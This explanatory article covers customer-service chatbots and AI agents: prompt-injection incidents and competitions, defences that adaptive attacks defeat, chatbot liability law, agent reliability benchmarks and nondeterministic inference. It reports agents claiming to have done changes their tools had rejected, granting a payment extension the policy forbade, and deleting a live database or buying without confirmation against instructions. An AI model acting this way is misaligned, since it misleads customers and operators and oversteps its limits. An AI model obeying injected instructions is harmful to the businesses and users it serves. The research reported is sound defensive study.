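In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology executive, instructed the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, to agree with whatever the customer said and to describe every reply as a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and the chatbot accepted, but he did not get the car. Other visitors had the chatbot write code or recommend rival brands. The dealer removed it.

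A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, tried to trace a missing parcel through the delivery company DPD's chatbot. It could not find the parcel or give him a number to call. When he asked, it wrote a poem about how useless the company was and then swore at him. DPD switched off the AI part of the chat and blamed an error after a system update the day before, so its own update may have weakened whatever normally prevented such replies.

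Bakke's and Beauchamp's messages affected only their own chats, because the next customer's prompt didn't include them. Microsoft's Tay, an earlier chatbot, could carry material from one user to another. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a young American and advertised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Users organised to send it racist and misogynist messages, and it soon posted similar ones to everybody. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

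It is unclear how much Tay learned from users in those 16 hours. Microsoft did not publish a full account of Tay's design, and some of the worst posts only repeated a user's words on request. Whether a chatbot learns from its users still matters to the operator. Starting a new chat clears an instruction like Bakke's, but if a system stores what users write and uses it in later replies to other people, someone has to find and remove the bad material. A modern assistant that adds past conversations to its searchable documents would have some of the same problem.

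### Tests of prompt injection

Public competitions have since measured how often people can make current models break their operators' rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. The researchers then tried a selection of the most effective attacks on 19 models, and nearly all of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

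In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which attackers placed hostile text in material that the agent had to process, such as emails. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate is a risk if an attacker can keep trying.

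Filters and special training help against known attacks, but they have often been weaker than their developers' tests suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences. The developers of most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

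The more dependable protection is to limit what a successful attack can achieve. If ordinary code sets the prices and the chatbot has no tool for selling cars, the worst result of an exchange like Bakke's is an embarrassing screenshot. An agent that can issue refunds or change bookings needs similar limits on its tools, because its output can lead to a wrong action.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

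Bakke's one-dollar Tahoe deal never went to court. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, he would probably have lost, at least on a claim of misrepresentation, because the customer must have relied reasonably on the statement. Someone who has just told a chatbot to agree with everything can hardly have relied reasonably on its answer. A customer who asks an ordinary question and gets a believable wrong answer has a much stronger case.

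The decision in *Moffatt* mentions no disclaimer, so it leaves open whether one would have protected the airline. Visitors to MyCity eventually had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. But Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to double-check a company's own information, and a general warning to do so is in tension with that view.

The ruling has been more influential as an example than as legal authority. It came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, an overview from July 2026, still traces companies' legal exposure for their chatbots' statements to this case. The principle that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers is not new, so courts elsewhere could well reach the same result.

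California has legislated on a different problem, the customer who can't get past the chatbot. Its governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue that serve customers living in California. Its text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, sets these main duties:

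- The business must not present a customer service chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled.
- During regular business hours, customers must have a simple way to ask for a human agent.
- The business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day.
- It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes, and all waits together under an hour.

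Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Hospitals, credit reporting agencies and some utility services are exempt.

The bill imposes a duty to make a good-faith effort, which is weaker than the right to reach a human that people often describe. The versions on CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that the bill became weaker over time. An early draft required human support within five minutes and a complaints process. A later one allowed 15 minutes, and the good-faith wording and the option of an appointment came after that. Business groups still objected. In a June 2026 letter, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, warned of significant costs and possibly worse service.

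The law doesn't require a chatbot's answers to be correct, so a Californian in Moffatt's position would still have to rely on older law to recover the money. The new law also would not have applied to two of the incidents above, because New York's chatbot belonged to a city government and Anysphere had annual revenue of about $100 million when Sam invented the login rule. Sam also replied by email, and the 15-minute limit doesn't cover email requests.

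## Whether an assistant that succeeds once succeeds every time

An assistant that can only talk may misstate a refund rule, but one that uses tools can refund the wrong order, and the customer might not notice for days. Companies receive the same kinds of request repeatedly, so one success in testing is weak evidence that such an agent is ready. Several studies from 2026 ran each task many times and found that two agents with nearly equal average scores can differ greatly in how many tasks they complete on every run.

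### A simulated customer, a policy and a database

Many tests of customer-service agents follow the design of *τ-bench* (2024). Yao and colleagues built an imaginary retailer with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets the company's policy and tools that read or change the company's database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following written instructions that give the customer's identity and goal. GPT-4 sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls.

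In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to meet two conditions to pass:

- The database must end in exactly the right state. Here the only change should be the return of the water bottle, refunded to her credit card.
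- The agent's messages must contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

Because the software compares databases, it doesn't have to judge the conversation, which can take any course. This works only if each task has a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each customer's instructions until they could find no ambiguity, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for suspicious failures. (Other researchers later found errors in the answer key anyway.)

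The simulated customer words its messages a little differently each time, so repeating a task tests how the agent handles both that variation and its own randomness. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this setting and estimate it as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, but its pass^8 on retail was only about 25%. GPT-5 has since completed 85% of the tasks in a successor to the test, though a higher average doesn't by itself show that repeated runs agree.

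### Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this on a larger scale in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, using Thinkingbox, a Microsoft test. Its 507 tasks cover five invented businesses: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Their policies run from about 900 to 3,700 words. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the database and fails if the agent makes an unwanted change or misses a required one. For 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message.

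The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. The table shows five of them. The last column, calculated from the other counts, gives the chance that a randomly chosen successful run came from a task the model completed on all 20 attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved | Success repeated 19 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 71% |
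| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 78% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 54 | 415 | 38 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on single attempts, but Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it solved on every attempt.

Claude Opus 5's failures were concentrated in some of the tasks. It succeeded in all 20 runs on 241 of the 507 tasks. If it had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row would have been 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, and it would probably not have had a perfect record on any of them. The 106 tasks that it never solved accounted for 62% of its failed runs. For Kimi-K3, the tasks that it never solved accounted for only 14%.

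Concentrated failures are easier for an operator to deal with, because a few trial runs will usually reveal them. With Kimi-K3, a successful trial is only weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

Most of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never solved can be solved. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it solved at least 75 of the 106. A model that behaves in much the same way every time may also misread a policy the same way each time. That would fit the pattern, but the study didn't test it.

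The pass^20 column needs some care. With 20 runs and *k* = 20, Yao and colleagues' estimator gives a task 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the average is simply the share of tasks always solved. Li and colleagues considered this too coarse for comparing models on hard tasks. Their Equation 9 instead raises each task's observed success rate to the power *k*:

$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{C_i}{N}\right)^k$$

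where *M* is the number of tasks, *N* the number of runs per task and *Cᵢ* the number of successes on task *i*. A task solved 19 times out of 20 adds 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, to the sum instead of nothing. One solved 18 times adds 0.12, and one solved ten times adds about a millionth.

The researchers acknowledge that this formula, on average, overstates how reliable agents are. Counting only perfect records would lower Kimi-K3's score from 17.6% to 13.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 46.9% to 45.6%. Claude Opus 5's published score of 47.53% is 241 divided by 507, so it appears to count only perfect records already, and the formula would probably give a slightly higher score. These differences are small compared with the gap between Kimi-K3 and the other two.

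Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, which GPT-5.4-mini plays. It is always cooperative, reveals facts only when asked, and can send at most ten follow-up messages. Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of these messages for invented or contradictory facts. The checkers flagged 6.3% of them, and human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample, so the simulated user's mistakes probably explain few of the failures. The agents mostly ran at medium reasoning effort, with at most 4,096 tokens per response, and some might do better with more effort or more tokens.

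Results also varied widely between businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of runs for the online shop but 8% for the car insurer. Even Opus 5's completion rate ranged from 81% for the shop to 50% for hotel bookings. An operator who tests an agent on returns and refunds would learn little about how it handles insurance claims.

Short coding tasks don't reveal these differences. Li and colleagues also gave eight of the models a standard set of Python exercises, and their scores were within 4.5 points of each other, compared with a 47-point spread on Thinkingbox. GPT-5.4 solved 88% of the exercises on all five attempts.

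### Wrong actions behind a normal-looking chat

The researchers sorted the failed runs into four types. The shares are averages over 14 models, and each example comes from a real run.

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered tool problem | 79.9% | A bank employee with read-only access to a system asked for write access. The tool returned an error because he already had some access. The agent told him it had made the upgrade. |
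| Wrong change | 10.3% | An insurance customer had already used both of the payment extensions that the policy allowed in a year. The agent looked this up and then granted a third. |
| Incomplete resolution | 7.0% | A mixer was stuck with the carrier. The agent marked the complaint as solved and broke off in mid-sentence. |
| No change made | 2.9% | A parcel was marked as delivered but had not arrived. The agent reported the status of the customer's ticket but did not put it on hold, as the policy required. |

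The share attributed to tool problems probably overstates how often they were the cause. The software checks for tool problems first and gives each run only one label, so a run with a failed lookup early on and a misread policy later would count as a tool problem. Tool errors are also common in general, with Opus 5 averaging 1.7 per run across all runs, including successful ones.

Many failures would be hard for an operator to tell from successes. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 85% ended with a final message, a signal that the work was complete and no open question. In 81% of the failures, the run ended this way and the agent had also used a tool that changes records. In 67%, both were true and the last tool response contained no explicit error.

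The database comparison showed that at least one field had the wrong value in 78% of the failed runs, and that 43% of them contained a change nobody had asked for. In 477 of the 507 tasks, however, the test still passes an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly.

Agents have also taken wrong actions outside tests. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025. An AI assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In both cases the user relied on the agent to respect a limit that it could cross. Enforcing such limits in ordinary code is safer than stating them in an instruction.

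Li and colleagues raised the pass@1 of three Qwen models by training them in the sandbox on tasks outside the test set and rewarding only the runs that passed every check. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra, while the older Qwen3.6-27B rose from 32.9% to 53.2% and the small Qwen3.5-9B from 5.7% to 13.3%. The researchers chose practice tasks that a model solved some of the time, where consistency has the most room to improve. But they report no pass^20 for the trained models, so the training may have made successes more common without making them repeatable. The models also practised in the same kind of simulated business as the test, so the gain might be smaller with a real company's tools.

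### Measuring reliability apart from ability

At Princeton, Rabanser and colleagues took a broader approach. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase their requests.
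- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results when it does.

Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

The study's consistency formula comes from the variance of a result that is either success or failure. If a task succeeds with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². An agent's score is the average of this quantity over all tasks, using each task's observed success rate as *p*. With the study's five runs per task, the score somewhat overstates consistency on average. A task with a true success rate of 50%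 should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes come out lopsided by chance.

The researchers tested 15 models released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* and 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files. Accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the others. Consistency stayed low even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

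Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. On the airline tasks, the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged the violations, so the exact counts are less certain than the results of the database checks.

Agents coped better with broken tools than with rephrased requests. When the researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time, most models lost little accuracy. Some lost much more when GPT-4o reworded the requests without changing their meaning. An agent can detect a timeout and try again, but it gets no such signal when it misunderstands a rephrased request.

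This is compatible with Thinkingbox, where most failed runs contained a tool problem, because the two studies cover different problems. Retrying is enough after a temporary fault, but it doesn't help with the bank employee's access request. There the tool was working correctly, and the error meant that the agent had to correct its plan by first revoking the employee's existing access.

Two models with equal accuracy may fail in very different ways, one on a known set of tasks and the other unpredictably. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will improve on its own as models get more capable, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that the measure becomes redundant only when a model always succeeds, and that current agents are far from that point.

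Differences in difficulty between tasks already matter at 20 attempts. If an agent's average success rate is *p*, its true pass^20, the probability that it solves a task on all 20 attempts, lies between *p*²⁰ and *p*. It equals *p*²⁰ when all tasks are equally hard and *p* when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^20 | Highest possible pass^20 |
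|---|---|---|
| 66.5% | 0.03% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

The objection is therefore nearly right for an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time. But at the success rates in Thinkingbox, readers can infer very little about repeatability from the average, as Astra and Kimi-K3 show.

Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on who checks its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may still be useful to an employee who reviews each refund, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds without review.

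### Altered information and other languages

Real agents often work with outdated procedures, incomplete requests and badly described tools. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested how such problems affect ten models. It altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedure, the information carried over from earlier, or the tool descriptions. Each alteration removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or replaced something correct with an error, for 12 kinds in total. Each altered task still had a solution, though sometimes the agent had to ask the user for a missing fact.

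The changes lowered average scores from 70.3 to 55.0 out of 100 on tasks from banking, consulting and law, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on tasks in everyday software, a relative loss of 26.4%. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. Two DeepSeek models with almost the same capability rating lost 4% and 47% on the professional tasks. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on those tasks, 2.5%, but lost 28% on the software tasks.

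On the software tasks, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage. When Xu and colleagues made a tool's description false, a Tencent model's success rate fell by 21 points, compared with 5 points when they removed a tool and 4 when they added a fake one. The groups had only about 20 cases each, but the pattern resembles the Princeton result. False descriptions may do more harm because they produce no error, whereas a missing tool is obvious.

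The researchers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and build on it. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem because the sample covers only one model and excludes runs in which it noticed the problem and recovered. The researchers also ran each version of a task only once, so some of the 30 runs might have failed even without the alteration.

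Each set had only 25 tasks, and none involved customer service, so the size of the losses may not carry over to a shop's assistant. An operator can still use the method, for example by putting last year's refund policy in the prompt and checking whether the agent detects the old date.

Changing the language is a test closer to customer service. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, adapted the successor to *τ-bench* to Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese. They ran GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and a Qwen model three times on each task. To find out where the difficulty lay, they translated different parts of the system:

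| What was not in English | pass@1 | pass^3 divided by pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Conversation | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Tool descriptions | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Conversation, tools, policy and database | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The last column is roughly the chance that an agent which has just completed a task will complete it again on both of the next two attempts. Even in English, that chance was only about two in three.

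Performance barely changed when only the conversation was in another language. Most of the loss appeared when the tools and the rest of the business were in that language too. With everything translated, pass@1 ranged from 0.45 in Thai to 0.58 in Chinese. The row for tool descriptions covers two models instead of three, so it isn't strictly comparable. A company with English systems might therefore serve Thai customers about as well as English-speaking ones, while a Thai company with Thai records would get worse results from the same model.

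English results also poorly predicted which tasks would be difficult. Retail was the Qwen model's best area in English, at 0.59, and its worst after full translation, at 0.25. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest success rate of the three models in the translated businesses but the lowest rate of repeated success.

Bad translation may explain some of the loss. A Gemini model translated the material, and native speakers found only four serious errors in the 1,004 items they reviewed. But reviewers approved 2,894 corrections in all, which went into a release made after the experiments.

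### Randomness, task length and unclear requests

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing randomness would make agents that operate a desktop computer succeed every time on tasks they can complete once. One agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only 36% on all ten.

They then made three smaller models always choose the most probable token, using software that also stops other requests on the server from affecting the output. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Each model still solved fewer tasks in all three runs than in a single run, so something else was varying, such as the state of the screen. Always choosing the most probable token can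 also lock an agent into a bad plan.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, but how much its performance drops depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score, which included partial credit for completed steps, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Adding a memory of earlier steps didn't improve any model's results on the longer tasks.

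In the desktop experiments, clearer requests improved consistency more than fixed token choices did. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. The share rose from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36% to 38% for a Kimi model. Letting a simulated user explain what was wrong after a failed attempt, with up to five retries, raised the GPT-5 agent's share to 63%.

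Part of this gain came from information in the test's own grading script, which the researchers used to write the clearer instructions. Still, it suggests that some inconsistency comes from interpreting an unclear request differently each time. A customer-service agent can avoid some of that by asking the customer to clarify before it changes anything, provided the customer knows the answer.

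## Why the same input can get different answers from the same model

Most assistants choose tokens partly at random, so two customers who send the same message can get different replies. Turning that randomness off doesn't guarantee identical replies, because small rounding differences in the model's calculations vary with how many other requests the server is handling. Occasionally, a fault in the software that runs the model also affects only some requests.

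### Random choice of tokens

When a system samples, it draws pseudo-random numbers determined by a starting value called the seed, so fixing the seed gives the same numbers every time. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed controls only this source of variation, so the probabilities the system samples from can still shift.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured how much temperature matters for agents. The study ran four models five times on each of 20 questions and counted the different sequences of actions they took.

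| Model | Different sequences at temperature 0 | at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Temperature affected the models' actions more than their accuracy, which moved by no more than two points for any model. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro took identical actions in over 99% of runs, and its actions didn't vary as expected until the researchers also set the nucleus sampling threshold below 1. Operators should therefore measure how much replies vary rather than infer it from the settings.

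Members of the public usually can't choose the settings. For *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer put 200 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, asking each one 50 times for users in Germany and 50 times for users in the United States. The questions called for lists, such as board games to try. Two answers from the same service to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. The study didn't check whether the answers were right, and it couldn't separate the effect of random token choice from differences in web searches or in which server handled the request. Even ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and cited the same sites often differed.

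### Rounding and the order of addition

At a temperature of zero there is no random number to draw, so an identical prompt ought to give an identical reply. It often doesn't, and the reason starts with how computers store numbers. Models commonly run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078125, and anything less than halfway there rounds down to 1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers:

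$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078125, \qquad (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1$$

On the left, the two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is just over half a step, so the total rounds up. On the right, each small number is added to the 1 separately and is too small to change it, so the total stays at 1.

A model computes its logits through long chains of such sums. A kernel, a program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), divides the work among many cores, and the best division depends on how much work there is. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

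- **The request is alone on the server.** Some cores would be idle, so the kernel has one core add *a* + *b* and another add *c* + *d*, and then combines them as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*).
- **Three other requests arrive with it.** There is now enough work for every core, so one core adds all four numbers in turn, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*.

Suppose the kernel adds 1, 0.001, 0.0016 and 0.0027, rounding to bfloat16 after every step. The result is 1.0078125 when the request runs alone and 1 when it is batched with other requests.

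Servers process requests in batches because this is much faster than handling them one by one. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size can change many times during a reply. Other people's traffic can therefore change a customer's answer, even though none of their text enters the customer's prompt. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identified this as the main reason replies vary at a temperature of zero.

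Horace He showed that parallel work on a GPU isn't enough to explain the different answers users see. The usual explanation, a version of which Yuan and colleagues gave, had been that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the additions happen in an unpredictable order too. This can happen, but when He multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit, although many cores had worked in parallel. The kernels that a model uses to generate text combine their partial sums in a fixed order for a given batch size, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give exactly the same replies. But when He multiplied one row of a matrix on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the row's result changed.

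Yuan and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They tested 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs, always choosing the most probable token. Across these combinations, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three of the contest's 30 problems. The length of its replies typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of a model of similar size that doesn't reason at length varied by only 1.7 points. With 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, the variation in both models' accuracy disappeared.

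Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who trained a model to avoid small margins, found the same pattern at the level of single tokens. When a small Qwen model ran in a batch of 32 instead of alone, its top choice changed at 320 of 32,640 positions in bfloat16, at 45 in a more precise 16-bit format, and at none in 32-bit. The effect also depended on input length. Batch size made no difference with inputs of 512 tokens, but with inputs of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the margin at more than half of the positions. A tester who used only 512-token prompts would therefore miss the effect.

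### A thousand identical requests

To see the effect on whole replies, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the variety must therefore have come from later points where the top candidate tokens were nearly tied.

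The remedy is to make the kernels batch-invariant, meaning they add the numbers for each request in the same order no matter how many other requests there are. In the four-number example, the kernel would always compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*), even when splitting the sum only adds work. With such kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

He measured how much batch-invariant kernels slow generation in a separate test, in which a smaller Qwen model wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens. The standard software took 26 seconds. A first version with these kernels took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software.

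### Different wording or a different answer

"Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, so that difference does no harm. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a busier server changes the result as well as the wording. It gave two models 1,319 grade-school maths problems at three levels of load: eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
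|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7–94.0% | 94.6–94.9% |

Only about one in 25 text changes also changed the answer, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy. An operator who looked only at the average would see no problem, but a customer who asks one of the 33 affected questions may get a right or wrong answer depending on how busy the system is.

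These problems were easy for both models, and answers change more often on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,163 problems chosen to be near the limit of its ability. On a repeat at a temperature of zero, its single answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 18.9% of them.

In a separate test on 200 maths problems, Xu and colleagues checked how much of this was due to batching. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between two runs. When they sent requests one at a time, four changed. Those four may have changed because of other customers' requests on the same server, which the researchers couldn't control, or because of something else in the provider's system.

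One geometry problem shows how a difference in wording can lead to an error. The task is to find the sum of two angles in a figure formed by two tangents to a circle. Two replies match for their first 1,523 characters, then diverge mid-sentence. One correctly gets 180° from the fact that the angles of a quadrilateral add up to 360°. The other begins working through a series of triangles, assumes that two sides are equal, which the problem does not state, and gets 120°. The incorrect reply is nearly twice as long and reads just as plausibly.

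Anyone who compares two versions of a system by testing each once could easily mistake this variation for the effect of an update. When Xu and colleagues ran the unchanged model twice on the 200 problems, it appeared to have lost the ability to solve nine and learned to solve six. When each problem was sampled 128 times and success rates were compared, the share of the 1,163 borderline problems that seemed to change fell from 18.9% to 0.8%.

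Commercial models vary in their final answers too. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models four versions of each of 60 graduate economics problems and ran each version five times at a temperature of zero. On average, the final answer changed about two times for every three sets of five runs. Batching may explain only part of this, because the requests went through a gateway that forwards them to outside providers. Two runs of the same question may have reached different companies' hardware.

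### Repeatable replies in 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, now offer a mode that fixes the order of addition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's mode within weeks of He's article, using kernels from Thinking Machines Lab. vLLM's documentation recommends its mode for debugging, testing and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, goes further and describes batch-invariant kernels throughout the model's software, with very little loss of speed.

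For most operators, the slowdown has been greater. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a server processed ten ordinary requests at 845 tokens a second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931, because larger batches are more efficient. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the total fell to 415. The paper suggests this might be why, as of January 2026, operators mostly used repeatable answers for debugging and checking, and seldom for real customers.

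Newer methods add less overhead. Gond and colleagues' system generates text with the fast kernels, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and regenerates it from the first token that doesn't match. It checks only requests that need repeatable output. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to 256 places with dummy entries, so the batch size stays constant during generation. This produced 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but when a server has few requests, most of the computation goes to dummy entries.

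Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already add numbers in a fixed order, and that much of the variation arises when the server switches between kernels as the batch grows. Their software fixes the choice of kernel in advance. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard settings, while the built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. However, it needs tuning for the expected traffic, and in the worst mismatch between tuning and traffic, it took four times as long as with the right tuning.

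The built-in modes also don't work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, September 2026) compared complete sets of logits bit for bit while changing the batch, how the server split the prompt, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. vLLM's mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B the modes of both programs failed some comparisons of every kind. With one kernel, for example, vLLM's results matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons where only the batch changed. Most mismatches this small wouldn't change a token, but an operator who needs repeatable answers should test the mode with the model they use.

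### Anthropic's three bugs

Unlike rounding differences, which push answers in no particular direction, a fault in the serving software can make answers consistently worse for the requests it affects, even with the same model and prompt. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025, and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

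The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work over its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing.

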